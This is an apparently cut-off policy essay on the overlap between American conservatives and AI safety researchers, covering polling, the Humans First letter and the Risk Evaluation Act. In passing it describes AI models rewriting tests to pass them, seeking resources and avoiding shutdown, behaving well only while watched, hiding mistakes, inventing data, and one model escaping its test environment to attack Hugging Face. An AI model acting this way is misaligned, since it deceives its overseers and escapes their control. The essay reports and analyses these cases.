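The technical worry starts from how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and rewards it whenever the program passes its tests. The model may learn to fix the fault, or it may learn to pass the tests by any available means, including rewriting them. If nobody catches the cheating, both kinds of behaviour earn the same reward, and the developers can't easily tell which one they have trained.

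The difference matters more as the model becomes more capable and its owners give it more freedom. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid human control, even if it has no hatred of people. A system that can recognise a test also has a reason to behave well until the test is over. If it were much better than people at planning, persuasion and computer security, its makers might not get a second chance to correct it.

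Sceptics doubt several of these steps. Models may not have stable goals, and developers may learn from small failures before they face a large one. Small failures have already happened. OpenAI disclosed six new cases in September 2026 in which its systems hid mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet without permission, according to Rasley's article *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence* on the website Conservative HQ. Earlier that year its systems had attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. These cases are good evidence that AI systems act against their makers' wishes and that the makers can fail to notice, but the claim that such a system could overpower humanity is still a forecast.

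Most of the right's arguments would still apply even if engineers could make AI do what its developers intend, because conservatives object to the people deciding how it is used. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely boy talking until three in the morning may be doing exactly what the company built it to do. Software that replaces a call centre does what its buyer wanted. Meta's staff had given written approval for "sensual" chats between its chatbots and children.

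Some conservative arguments do overlap with those of the researchers. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so if ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine's suicide, it did something its makers had tried to prevent, which would be a small example of the problem that worries researchers. The two evangelical ministers who wrote to Trump in 2025 also objected to machines that nobody knows how to control.

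If AI stopped improving, researchers who fear extinction could relax a little, but conservatives' concerns about children and jobs would remain. Today's chatbots would still be on children's phones, and employers would go on replacing staff for years with the AI they already had. A pause in building frontier models would therefore do little for Megan Garcia's cause. Conservatives can also make their case without persuading sceptical voters that a machine could have goals. But even if Congress passed every child-safety bill they want, the danger of extinction would remain, because measures such as age checks would do nothing to contain a superintelligence.

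### The Humans First letter

The remedies that conservatives and AI safety researchers propose became much more similar in mid-May 2026, when more than 60 of Trump's allies wrote to him about frontier models. Humans First, the conservative group Amy Kremer chairs, organised the letter. The letter supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before companies deploy them, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*.

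Mandatory government approval was the bold part of the proposal. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the government examine their most advanced models early for national security reviews, as the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reported. Under an arrangement like that, the company still decides whether to release the model, whereas mandatory approval would give that decision to officials. Axios found that even members of the administration who favoured testing had backed away from mandatory approval.

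The Humans First signers compared AI with nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and aircraft systems, which it certifies, to illustrate how AI could be controlled. The 2023 extinction statement also mentions nuclear weapons, but to illustrate how much harm AI could do. The Humans First comparison suits a conservative audience, because people who dislike regulation still expect the government to inspect aeroplanes.

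Aviation is a useful model for requiring manufacturers to prove a product is safe before it carries passengers, but it is less useful for designing the tests themselves. Aircraft standards rest on well-understood physics and evidence from a century of crashes, and a wing behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which may not be true of an AI model. The nuclear comparison has a different weakness. Enriched uranium is hard to make and inspectors can weigh it, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. Checking a model just before its release would be too late if someone had already stolen it.

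The dangers in the letter are mostly different from the one AI safety researchers fear most, which is a model escaping human control. The letter's list, as quoted by Gizmodo, covers cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and national defence. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* adds children, workers and the American "way of life". Most of these harms require a malicious user or a careless company. That same month, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested further subjects for review in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), including a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, its ability to do AI research alone, and risky uses inside the company that made it. A model would need abilities like the first two to escape human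 control. One government laboratory could test for both sets of dangers, but it would have to decide which to prioritize.

About three dozen of the signers were church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Bannon, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, the activist Ryan Girdusky and Geoffrey Miller. At least one signer, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, came from the AI safety community. His signature is weak evidence that safety campaigners had found some pastors to promote their message, as an opponent could say. Bannon had been warning about AI and jobs for a year, and the complaint about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public sounds much more like him than like a computer scientist.

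### The Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley had already tried to address researchers' and populists' fears in one law. On 29 September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill on AI testing, while the White House was warning that regulation could hold back American companies, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for "advanced" AI systems, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who released an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

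The bill is weaker than it first appears, because it requires developers to take part in the programme but not to pass. A company could cooperate fully, receive a terrible report and still release its model immediately. The Humans First letter asked for more.

The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers both sets of fears. It includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its makers, for instance by hiding what it can do. It also includes attacks by foreign adversaries and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The department would have to assess existential threats to humanity and propose ways to manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, a surprising option for a Republican's bill to include. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans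 First* (2025), the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, begins with the more familiar subjects of national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

Some of the drafting is loose. The definition of loss of control, for example, covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which technically includes a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when asked for two.

Safety researchers still liked the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, and its article *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill "an exciting step" and praises its attention to scheming. But the article also notes that companies would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally, and that the bill has no plan for superintelligence built abroad. Populists might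 not mind either gap. Their concern about chatbots befriending children, for example, doesn't apply to a model used only inside a company, whereas the article argues that a superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its makers put it to use.

Technical progress has since made the bill's threshold look too high. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so the bill would not have covered them. A LessWrong user called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*), though another replied that Anthropic's most powerful models may still have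 used more than that many operations. The bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since the day Hawley introduced it, when it was referred to Cruz's Commerce Committee. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one co-sponsor, a Democrat.

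### Bannon's signature

Bannon signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Reuters asked him for comment and got no immediate reply, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). It is unclear from his signature which of the statement's reasons persuaded him.

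*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the institute's dangers in order, starting with lost jobs and economic power, then threats to freedom, dignity, control and national security, and finally extinction. In 2023, extinction was the only danger named. The statement would lift the ban only with both scientific agreement, which researchers trust, and public support, which populists trust. Bannon can therefore sign without trusting the scientists, because the public would also have to agree.

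The Center for AI Safety described the new statement as building on its own 2023 statement and counted more than 50,000 signatures on the new one. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed in 2023 but were not among the new statement's launch signatories. Saying that AI might kill everyone had committed them to nothing, but supporting a ban would have meant giving up what their companies were trying to build.

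The two camps have since cooperated. In March 2026 the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI.

### Geoffrey Miller's talk

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about ten years to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, wanted to reach a different audience when he spoke at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference. He posted the text of his talk on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk since 2009 (geoffreymiller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*). He told readers that AI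 safety advocates mostly lean left and were ignoring potential allies on the right, and that he had tried to start his talk from beliefs the conference audience already held.

Miller opened his talk with the risk of human extinction. He said that nobody really understands how today's models work, that the head of every major AI company had warned of the danger, and that he put the chance of doom at well over 50%. But he said many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he talks about this, so he spent most of the talk arguing that even if humanity survived, superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion.

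Nationalists want strong borders, so he told them that the country also needs digital ones. He said superintelligent machines would take American jobs, multiply faster than any immigrants and never assimilate. Everyone would end up on welfare funded by AI companies, he predicted, husbands would stop being breadwinners, and children would become wards of the state. Young people would find artificial lovers so attentive that no human seemed worth marrying. He described AI developers as mostly liberal atheists who were summoning a "sand-god", a reference to the sand used to make silicon chips.

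AI safety researchers fear a machine that its makers can't control. Miller also warned of superintelligent tutors that would teach children whatever values the AI companies chose, which assumes that the companies could control them. The two warnings are consistent, because the tutors belong to a future in which humanity avoids extinction. But his demand for an immediate worldwide shutdown still depended on the researchers' argument about losing control. He answered the objection that China would build superintelligence anyway by saying that both countries were racing off a cliff, and that neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban once it understood this. That answer works only if the machine would escape its owners' control. If a Chinese superintelligence would obey the Chinese government, social harms in America, such as the collapse of marriage, would not deter that government from building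 it.

Both governments would also have to be nearly certain of disaster. Miller said most AI safety experts put the risk at 20% or more. In a much broader 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimates for extinction or a similar catastrophe were between 5% and 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Those odds are terrible for humanity, but a government that feared its rival might accept them.

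Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong reader, wrote that he had expected to approve strongly of an appeal to conservatives in their own language, but found Miller "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed rationalists, as many LessWrong regulars call themselves, with venture capitalists and accelerationists as believers in a machine god. Sotala thought people persuaded by the talk would learn to discount those who had worked hardest on making AI safe. Miller's charge was strange because rationalists did a great deal to spread the fear of extinction that he began with, although some of them have also worked for AI companies.

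Sotala also noticed that Miller wanted to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue but presented AI as a project of the left. Liberals who heard this might decide they should support AI. Sotala also doubted that most big AI companies want people's closest relationships to be with machines, since several train their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play.

Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". He thought technical safety work would not slow the industry down, and that companies often used it to look responsible while they pressed ahead. He thought many rationalists were naive about this. On partisanship, he said different audiences need different arguments, and he would talk to liberals about inequality.

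Another reader, commenting on a copy of the talk posted elsewhere, asked whether Miller really shared his listeners' dislike of atheism and transhumanism. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. He accepted modest genetic selection but objected to machines replacing humanity, a narrower objection than his audience probably heard.

Stigma can restrain scientists where the law is weak, and few biologists would want to be known for cloning a person. But a stigma on everyone who works at an AI company would also fall on careful employees, and it might drive out those most likely to report a danger. Miller would consider this a small loss, because he thinks those employees mainly improve the company's reputation. His disagreement with Sotala is ultimately about whether technical safety research can succeed in time, which safety researchers also dispute.

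### Would agreement on testing last?

By July 2026 the government was already deciding which frontier models people could use. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing them, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Officials acting case by case for security reasons don't have to decide whether a model threatens jobs or might escape control, as a permanent approval office would.

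Most safety researchers would approve a model that did a junior accountant's work perfectly and showed no sign of deception in any test. Hawley would have a reason to object, since his bill treats serious damage to labour markets as an adverse incident. Populists could easily overlook a model that only a company's own engineers use, to design the next generation of AI. Researchers would want to examine that model first, because AI that improves AI could quickly move beyond human supervision. Kaplan discusses limits that each laboratory would adopt for itself to prevent this, but the people who signed the Humans First letter don't trust AI companies to police themselves.

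Conservative critics and safety researchers could also disagree about who should test AI models. Rasley, the editor of Conservative HQ, accepts that AI is dangerous, but he rejects METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, as "just another group of globalists" and objects to its connections with effective altruism and Anthropic. Testers should be independent of the companies they test, but excluding everyone with ties to effective altruism would deprive the government of many of the most experienced testers. Rasley says he would worry less about a model that had the Ten Commandments and the Constitution among its highest values. This raises the same problem that concerns safety researchers, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a powerful model holds those or any other particular values.

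An approval system would also revive the objection that regulation favours the largest companies. A writer for Blaze Media thinks all the right's fights over AI are about whether power will belong to a few people or to many. A populist might fear a handful of approved companies almost as much as having no tests.

The two camps also differ on foreign policy. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes a platform that Humans First published in October 2026, which included both measures. Export controls can serve both camps because they slow down a rival that nobody in Washington can inspect. Visa restrictions might keep some spies out of AI laboratories, but they could also keep out foreign safety researchers. Researchers who want a global agreement also need colleagues in China, and some professors at Chinese universities signed the 2023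 statement.

Populists and AI safety researchers can support the same law for different reasons. A law that tested AI models only for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid could probably keep the support of both groups, though it would leave out most of what each cares about. The Risk Evaluation Act would put off the harder decision about a permanent system. The Energy Department would test models first and, within 360 days of the law's enactment, recommend a system to Congress that covers both threats to humanity's existence and threats to the labour market.

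## Which arguments persuade conservative voters?

Conservative voters respond more to arguments about children, jobs and foreign enemies than to warnings of human extinction. Most Republicans tell pollsters that the government should test powerful AI models before companies release them. But few studies have measured persuasion. Most studies ask people whether they agree with a statement, and a person can agree without having changed their mind, caring much about the subject or voting on it.

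Sponsors also affect the results by choosing the questions. TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, found that 55% of people were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their own lives. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a study for the Institute for Family Studies, asked about society instead, and 71% of voters called AI concerning or a big threat. Both results may be right, since a mother may like using a chatbot to draft her emails but worry about her son using one. Most polls on AI regulation come from groups that want more of it. But Fox News, which isn't campaigning on AI, polled about 1,000 registered voters in May 2026 and also found that they considered regulation urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

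Republican interest in regulating AI goes back a few years. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, and found that a majority of Republicans came to support regulation after ChatGPT's release, though Democrats remained more supportive. More recently, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas, and their answers on AI regulation were unusually unpolarised.

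### Five quotations without names

Toscano and Stone surveyed nearly 6,200 voters, with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Because their institute campaigns against preemption, they tried to word the questions neutrally. Several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. In one part, respondents read unattributed quotations about AI from five public figures, in random order.

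| Speaker | What the quotation says | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and spreading it is a moral obligation | 32% |

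These figures cover all voters, so they don't show which quotation conservatives liked best. Leo's is also much the easiest to accept, because Altman could endorse "moral discernment" as readily as Bannon could, and agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law. Hawley's quotation makes a serious accusation, so its 44% is arguably more impressive, though still less than half.

People were almost evenly divided over Andreessen's quotation, with 31% disagreeing, but only 18% disagreed with Altman's. Voters seem more willing to accept AI as a source of scientific progress than as a moral duty. But each quotation contains several claims, and it is hard to tell which ones people were responding to. A voter might think AI is as important as electricity and still deny that anyone has an obligation to spread it.

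Toscano and Stone removed the names, which let them test the words alone. A campaign can't do that, because voters usually know who is speaking. Some Democrats who agreed with the anonymous passage about working people might have rejected it if it had carried Hawley's name, and some evangelicals may not want advice from a pope.

Voters were more united about punishing companies. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone also described five harms and asked whether the company should face major fines or penalties. Seventy per cent said yes if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% wanted penalties for giving a student wrong answers. People took a disaster as seriously as a suicide when the question described a specific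 event and named a company to blame. Support for penalties in the first three cases tended to be higher in the red states.

### Choosing the best and the worst message

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 82% of Republicans agreed in June 2026 that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Agreeing was easy because they didn't have to rank this risk against any other.

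For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans four randomly selected messages at a time. From each set, people chose the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to.

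This method, called best–worst or maximum difference scaling, uses two choices to settle five of the six possible comparisons among four messages. Suppose the messages concern a lost job, a child's chatbot friend, a biological weapon and human extinction. A respondent who picks the child as best and extinction as worst has ranked the child above the other three, and the job and the weapon above extinction. Each person made these choices 15 times, so they saw each message about three times. A message that people called best as often as worst scored around zero.

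Jobs came first on average and children second. The three messages about children all did about equally well, which suggests that the subject matters more than the wording. Existential risk came last overall, and worst or second worst in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and to the oldest respondents. (Doing better with Trump voters than with other people is not the same as beating jobs and children among Trump voters.)

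Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The study did not test these explanations, and the first fits the results badly, because weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. A simpler explanation for the Trump voters is that weapons make them think of enemies who might use them, and many of these voters already worry about terrorists and hostile governments.

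The ranking is relative, so the lowest-ranked message might still have persuaded people who saw it alone. Respondents were also predicting what they would do, and weren't asked to sign anything. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. That is a respectable conservative attitude, but it could lead Hawley's audience to agree with him without taking political action.

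Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that have a stake in which arguments persuade voters, including the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They want anger about AI's effects on jobs and children to lead to testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

### A warning and an incident

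A credible witness might help if talk of extinction sounds too abstract to conservatives. Engagious, a message-testing firm, tried this in the summer of 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script to show which passages they liked. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

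In the first round in late July, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The AI safety community has relied on such warnings since 2023. But conservatives who share Bannon's opinion of these men have little reason to trust them about the dangers of AI.

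For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious concluded that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" because people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

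The incident probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The new version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics before they heard about Hugging Face. It also called AI dehumanising instead of saying that it makes people dumber, a claim participants had resisted because they didn't think it applied to them. A cleaner test would have given randomly chosen halves of the same audience two scripts that differed only in the executives and the incident. Engagious did not publish the dial scores or the number of participants.

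The dehumanising message did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. This is surprising because conservative politicians and pastors have done much to develop the argument about human dignity. The message didn't mention God, though, and religious conservatives might respond differently to one that did.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, and tighter controls on chip exports. A campaigner who wants those policies may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world. The conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted the bureaucracy that would come with it.

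Engagious also tested a script for the other side. Participants doubted its promises of longer lives, abundant food and a tireless tutor for every child, and Engagious itself calls many of the script's arguments weak. The technology industry could probably write a better one by leaving out those promises and perhaps staying closer to Altman's quotation about science.

### Testing, with and without Trump's name

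Republican support for testing AI models looks solid. University of Maryland researchers had people consider arguments for and against regulation before answering, and 84% of Republicans still wanted decision-making AI programs to pass a government test before use, as did 81% of Democrats. Overall support had barely changed since 2024.

Several polls in May 2026 asked about AI testing while the White House was considering it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% of 750 Republican voters supported a plan for national security tests when told that Trump was considering it. The group, which lobbies for AI safeguards, also asked which kind of testing respondents preferred. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that 71% chose mandatory tests, 17% voluntary tests and 12% no tests before release.

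Linking AI testing to Trump's White House seems to have put off some Harris voters without adding many Trump voters. In a survey of 1,000 Americans reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported vetting when the question presented it as a White House proposal. When other questions left out the White House, the two groups supported testing equally, at close to 90%, so support among Trump voters had little room to rise. The questions differed in other ways too, so this was not a true experiment. By contrast, in 2019 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope reported that many Republicans moved towards a policy when told that Trump supported it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative.

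Talk of national security had a similar effect in the AI Policy Institute survey. Sixty-five per cent of Republicans supported national security testing of the most capable models, against 56% of Democrats. But 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety testing before release, a proposal whose name didn't mention national security. If the institute's roughly 340 Republicans were typical, mentioning national security widens the gap between the parties mostly by reducing support among Democrats. A politician who wants votes from both parties might do better to talk about safety instead.

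On 21 May Trump postponed the order on testing and said it might get in the way of America's lead over China. The next day the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Even more, 87%, wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The interviews presumably took place before Trump changed his mind. To find out whether his voters would follow him, a pollster would have to tell one random group that he supports mandatory testing, tell another that he opposes it, and tell a third nothing about him.

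### China as an argument for both sides

Competition with China is probably the most persuasive argument against AI regulation for Trump's most loyal supporters. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports a May survey that asked people whether they preferred to keep AI safe and well regulated, even if China moved faster, or to develop it as fast as possible, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety.

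An even split is much less support for regulation than the 70% to 90% it gets when the question mentions no tradeoff. It is also a weak result for the White House, which has made the race with China its main reason for opposing state laws. If that argument only splits MAGA voters evenly, it is unlikely to win over the rest of the party.

Change Research, a polling firm that mostly works for Democrats, asked 2,702 registered voters to make a similar choice in April. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most preferred stricter rules even if America lost its lead. More Republicans chose the stricter rules than rejected them, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats. In an earlier survey, in March 2025, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Politicians can usually promise both safety rules and a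 lead over China, so voters have to choose between them only when a pollster or an opponent forces the choice.

Voters' answers also depend on the alternative they are offered. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Trump voters preferred help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for companies to outcompete the rest of the world, by 50% to 24%. The wording favoured that answer because it included the possibility that the companies would profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". A critic of regulation could just as easily have worded the question to favour the companies, by mentioning Chinese cyberweapons.

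The same firm, which advises Democrats, found good support for Hawley's view that people want work rather than cheques. Asked how the government should protect Americans from losing jobs to AI, 51% of Trump voters wanted it to create well-paid jobs, 13% wanted direct payments, and 22% wanted no intervention.

Fear of China can also make conservatives want more control over AI. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 83% of Republican voters were very or somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to harm Americans. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Republicans supported export controls on AI, 11 points more than Democrats, the widest gap between the parties in its survey. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.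 Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is among conservative voters.

### How Republicans answer questions about state laws

Republicans are less sure about preemption than about testing. In June 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Trump voters opposed it by 44% to 23% (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 2025). In November the institute asked about putting preemption in a military spending bill and got nearly the same result (*New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 2025). Two other opponents of preemption, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*) and the progressive group Demand Progress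 (2025), also polled Republicans.

| Poll | Group | Against preemption | For | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Trump voters | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Republicans | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Trump voters | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Demand Progress, December 2025 | Republicans | 47% | 41% | 11% |

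All three sponsors oppose preemption. All four polls found more Republicans or Trump voters against it than for it, but the margin varies from 6 points to 21. The number of undecided people seems to explain much of this variation. Opposition is nearly the same in the Institute for Family Studies and Demand Progress polls, but support is far higher in the Demand Progress poll, where few people were unsure. Many undecided Republicans may lean towards preemption when a pollster presses them to choose. The institute's description of the opposition as "overwhelming" fits the country as a whole better than Trump voters.

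Mentioning children also makes a difference. Half of the Republicans in the Common Sense Media poll opposed the moratorium, but 68% said Congress should not stop states from regulating AI because this could roll back protections for children and teenagers. The second question included a reason to say yes and none to say no, so it is a poor measure of opinion, though it resembles the way a campaign advert would present the issue.

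In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll that offered voters three options, 47% of Republicans wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 20% wanted to bar states from regulating AI altogether. The most popular option, a compromise between the other two, is close to the position of Angela Paxton and other Republican critics of preemption.

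The survey found similar flexibility about data centres. Among all voters, 57% chose a local ban over a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% chose a ban over one with safety, security and worker protections. Local opposition may therefore be weaker than a two-option ballot suggests.

### An experiment with candidates

Voters can have an opinion about preemption without rejecting a candidate over it. Toscano and Stone ran a randomised experiment to test whether a candidate's position on AI affects support. They told each respondent about one candidate in the respondent's district, randomly assigning the candidate's party (Democrat or Republican) and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote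 for the candidate, and Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely".

Because people were randomly assigned a position to read about, the groups were similar on average, so any large difference in their answers came from the candidate they read about. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary poll, but it still measures what people say about an imaginary candidate. In a real election, voters also know the candidate's views on immigration and taxes, and who the opponent is. Toscano and Stone themselves say that such answers should be "taken with a grain of salt".

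Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were close to neutral on preemption, while those in the six states with large samples were more hostile to it. Toscano and Stone then sorted every state by Trump's share of the 2024 vote. Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption in the 17 states where he did best, but preferred them in the states where he did worst. These opposite reactions largely cancelled out in the national figures.

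Toscano and Stone attribute the difference to local politics but did not test a more exact cause. A likely one is that preemption would free Republicans in California from laws that Democrats wrote, while Republicans in Utah would lose laws that their own party wrote to protect children. On this view, both groups are choosing the level of government they trust to make the rules, not voting on a principle about states' rights.

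Michigan doesn't fit this explanation well. It is a swing state with a Democratic governor, yet its Republicans were among the most hostile to preemption in the study. Toscano and Stone also compared all the states only after noticing the difference in their six, and patterns found this way often disappear in later studies. The red-state result is too uncertain to plan a campaign around until another survey repeats it.

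The Institute for Family Studies' publicity was less careful than the study. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* says these voters "will oppose Republican candidates at the ballot box" who want to accelerate AI. The study itself claims that no pro-AI position benefits elected officials politically, although it found that blue-state Republicans favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

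Some Republican professionals reached a similar conclusion about children from their own polling. In December 2025, the firm of Tony Fabrizio, Trump's chief pollster in three campaigns, urged Republicans to back AI regulation to protect children, according to *Longtime Trump Pollster Reveals Ugly Forecast for Republicans Heading Into 2026* (2025). The firm said this would win parents' support.

Even a popular position wins few votes if voters care more about other issues. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research found that voters ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. A Republican who cares most about the border may dislike his senator's vote on AI and still vote to re-elect the senator. That voter is more likely to oppose the senator in a primary, where he can choose another Republican.

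Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, also has some of the best evidence on whether messages about AI can change votes. In surveys between January 2025 and March 2026, it showed people more than 1,000 political videos and measured how much each one raised support for Democrats. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires for profiting from AI while workers lost their jobs did better than videos on other topics. The published results don't separate Trump voters from everyone else, and they can't show what the same message would do for a Republican. Hawley uses much the same language about AI and the rich. If he persuades voters to blame the technology billionaires, some may also hold it against the Republican Party, because its president hosted those billionaires at a dinner.

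## Who organises the conservative campaigns, and what have they won?

Humans First is the most visible group on the right trying to organise worried voters to put pressure on politicians. It sent Trump the May 2026 letter asking for powerful AI models to require government approval. Its critics call it a front for liberal donors. They are partly right about how it began, though their own side faces similar questions about its funding.

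### How Humans First became conservative

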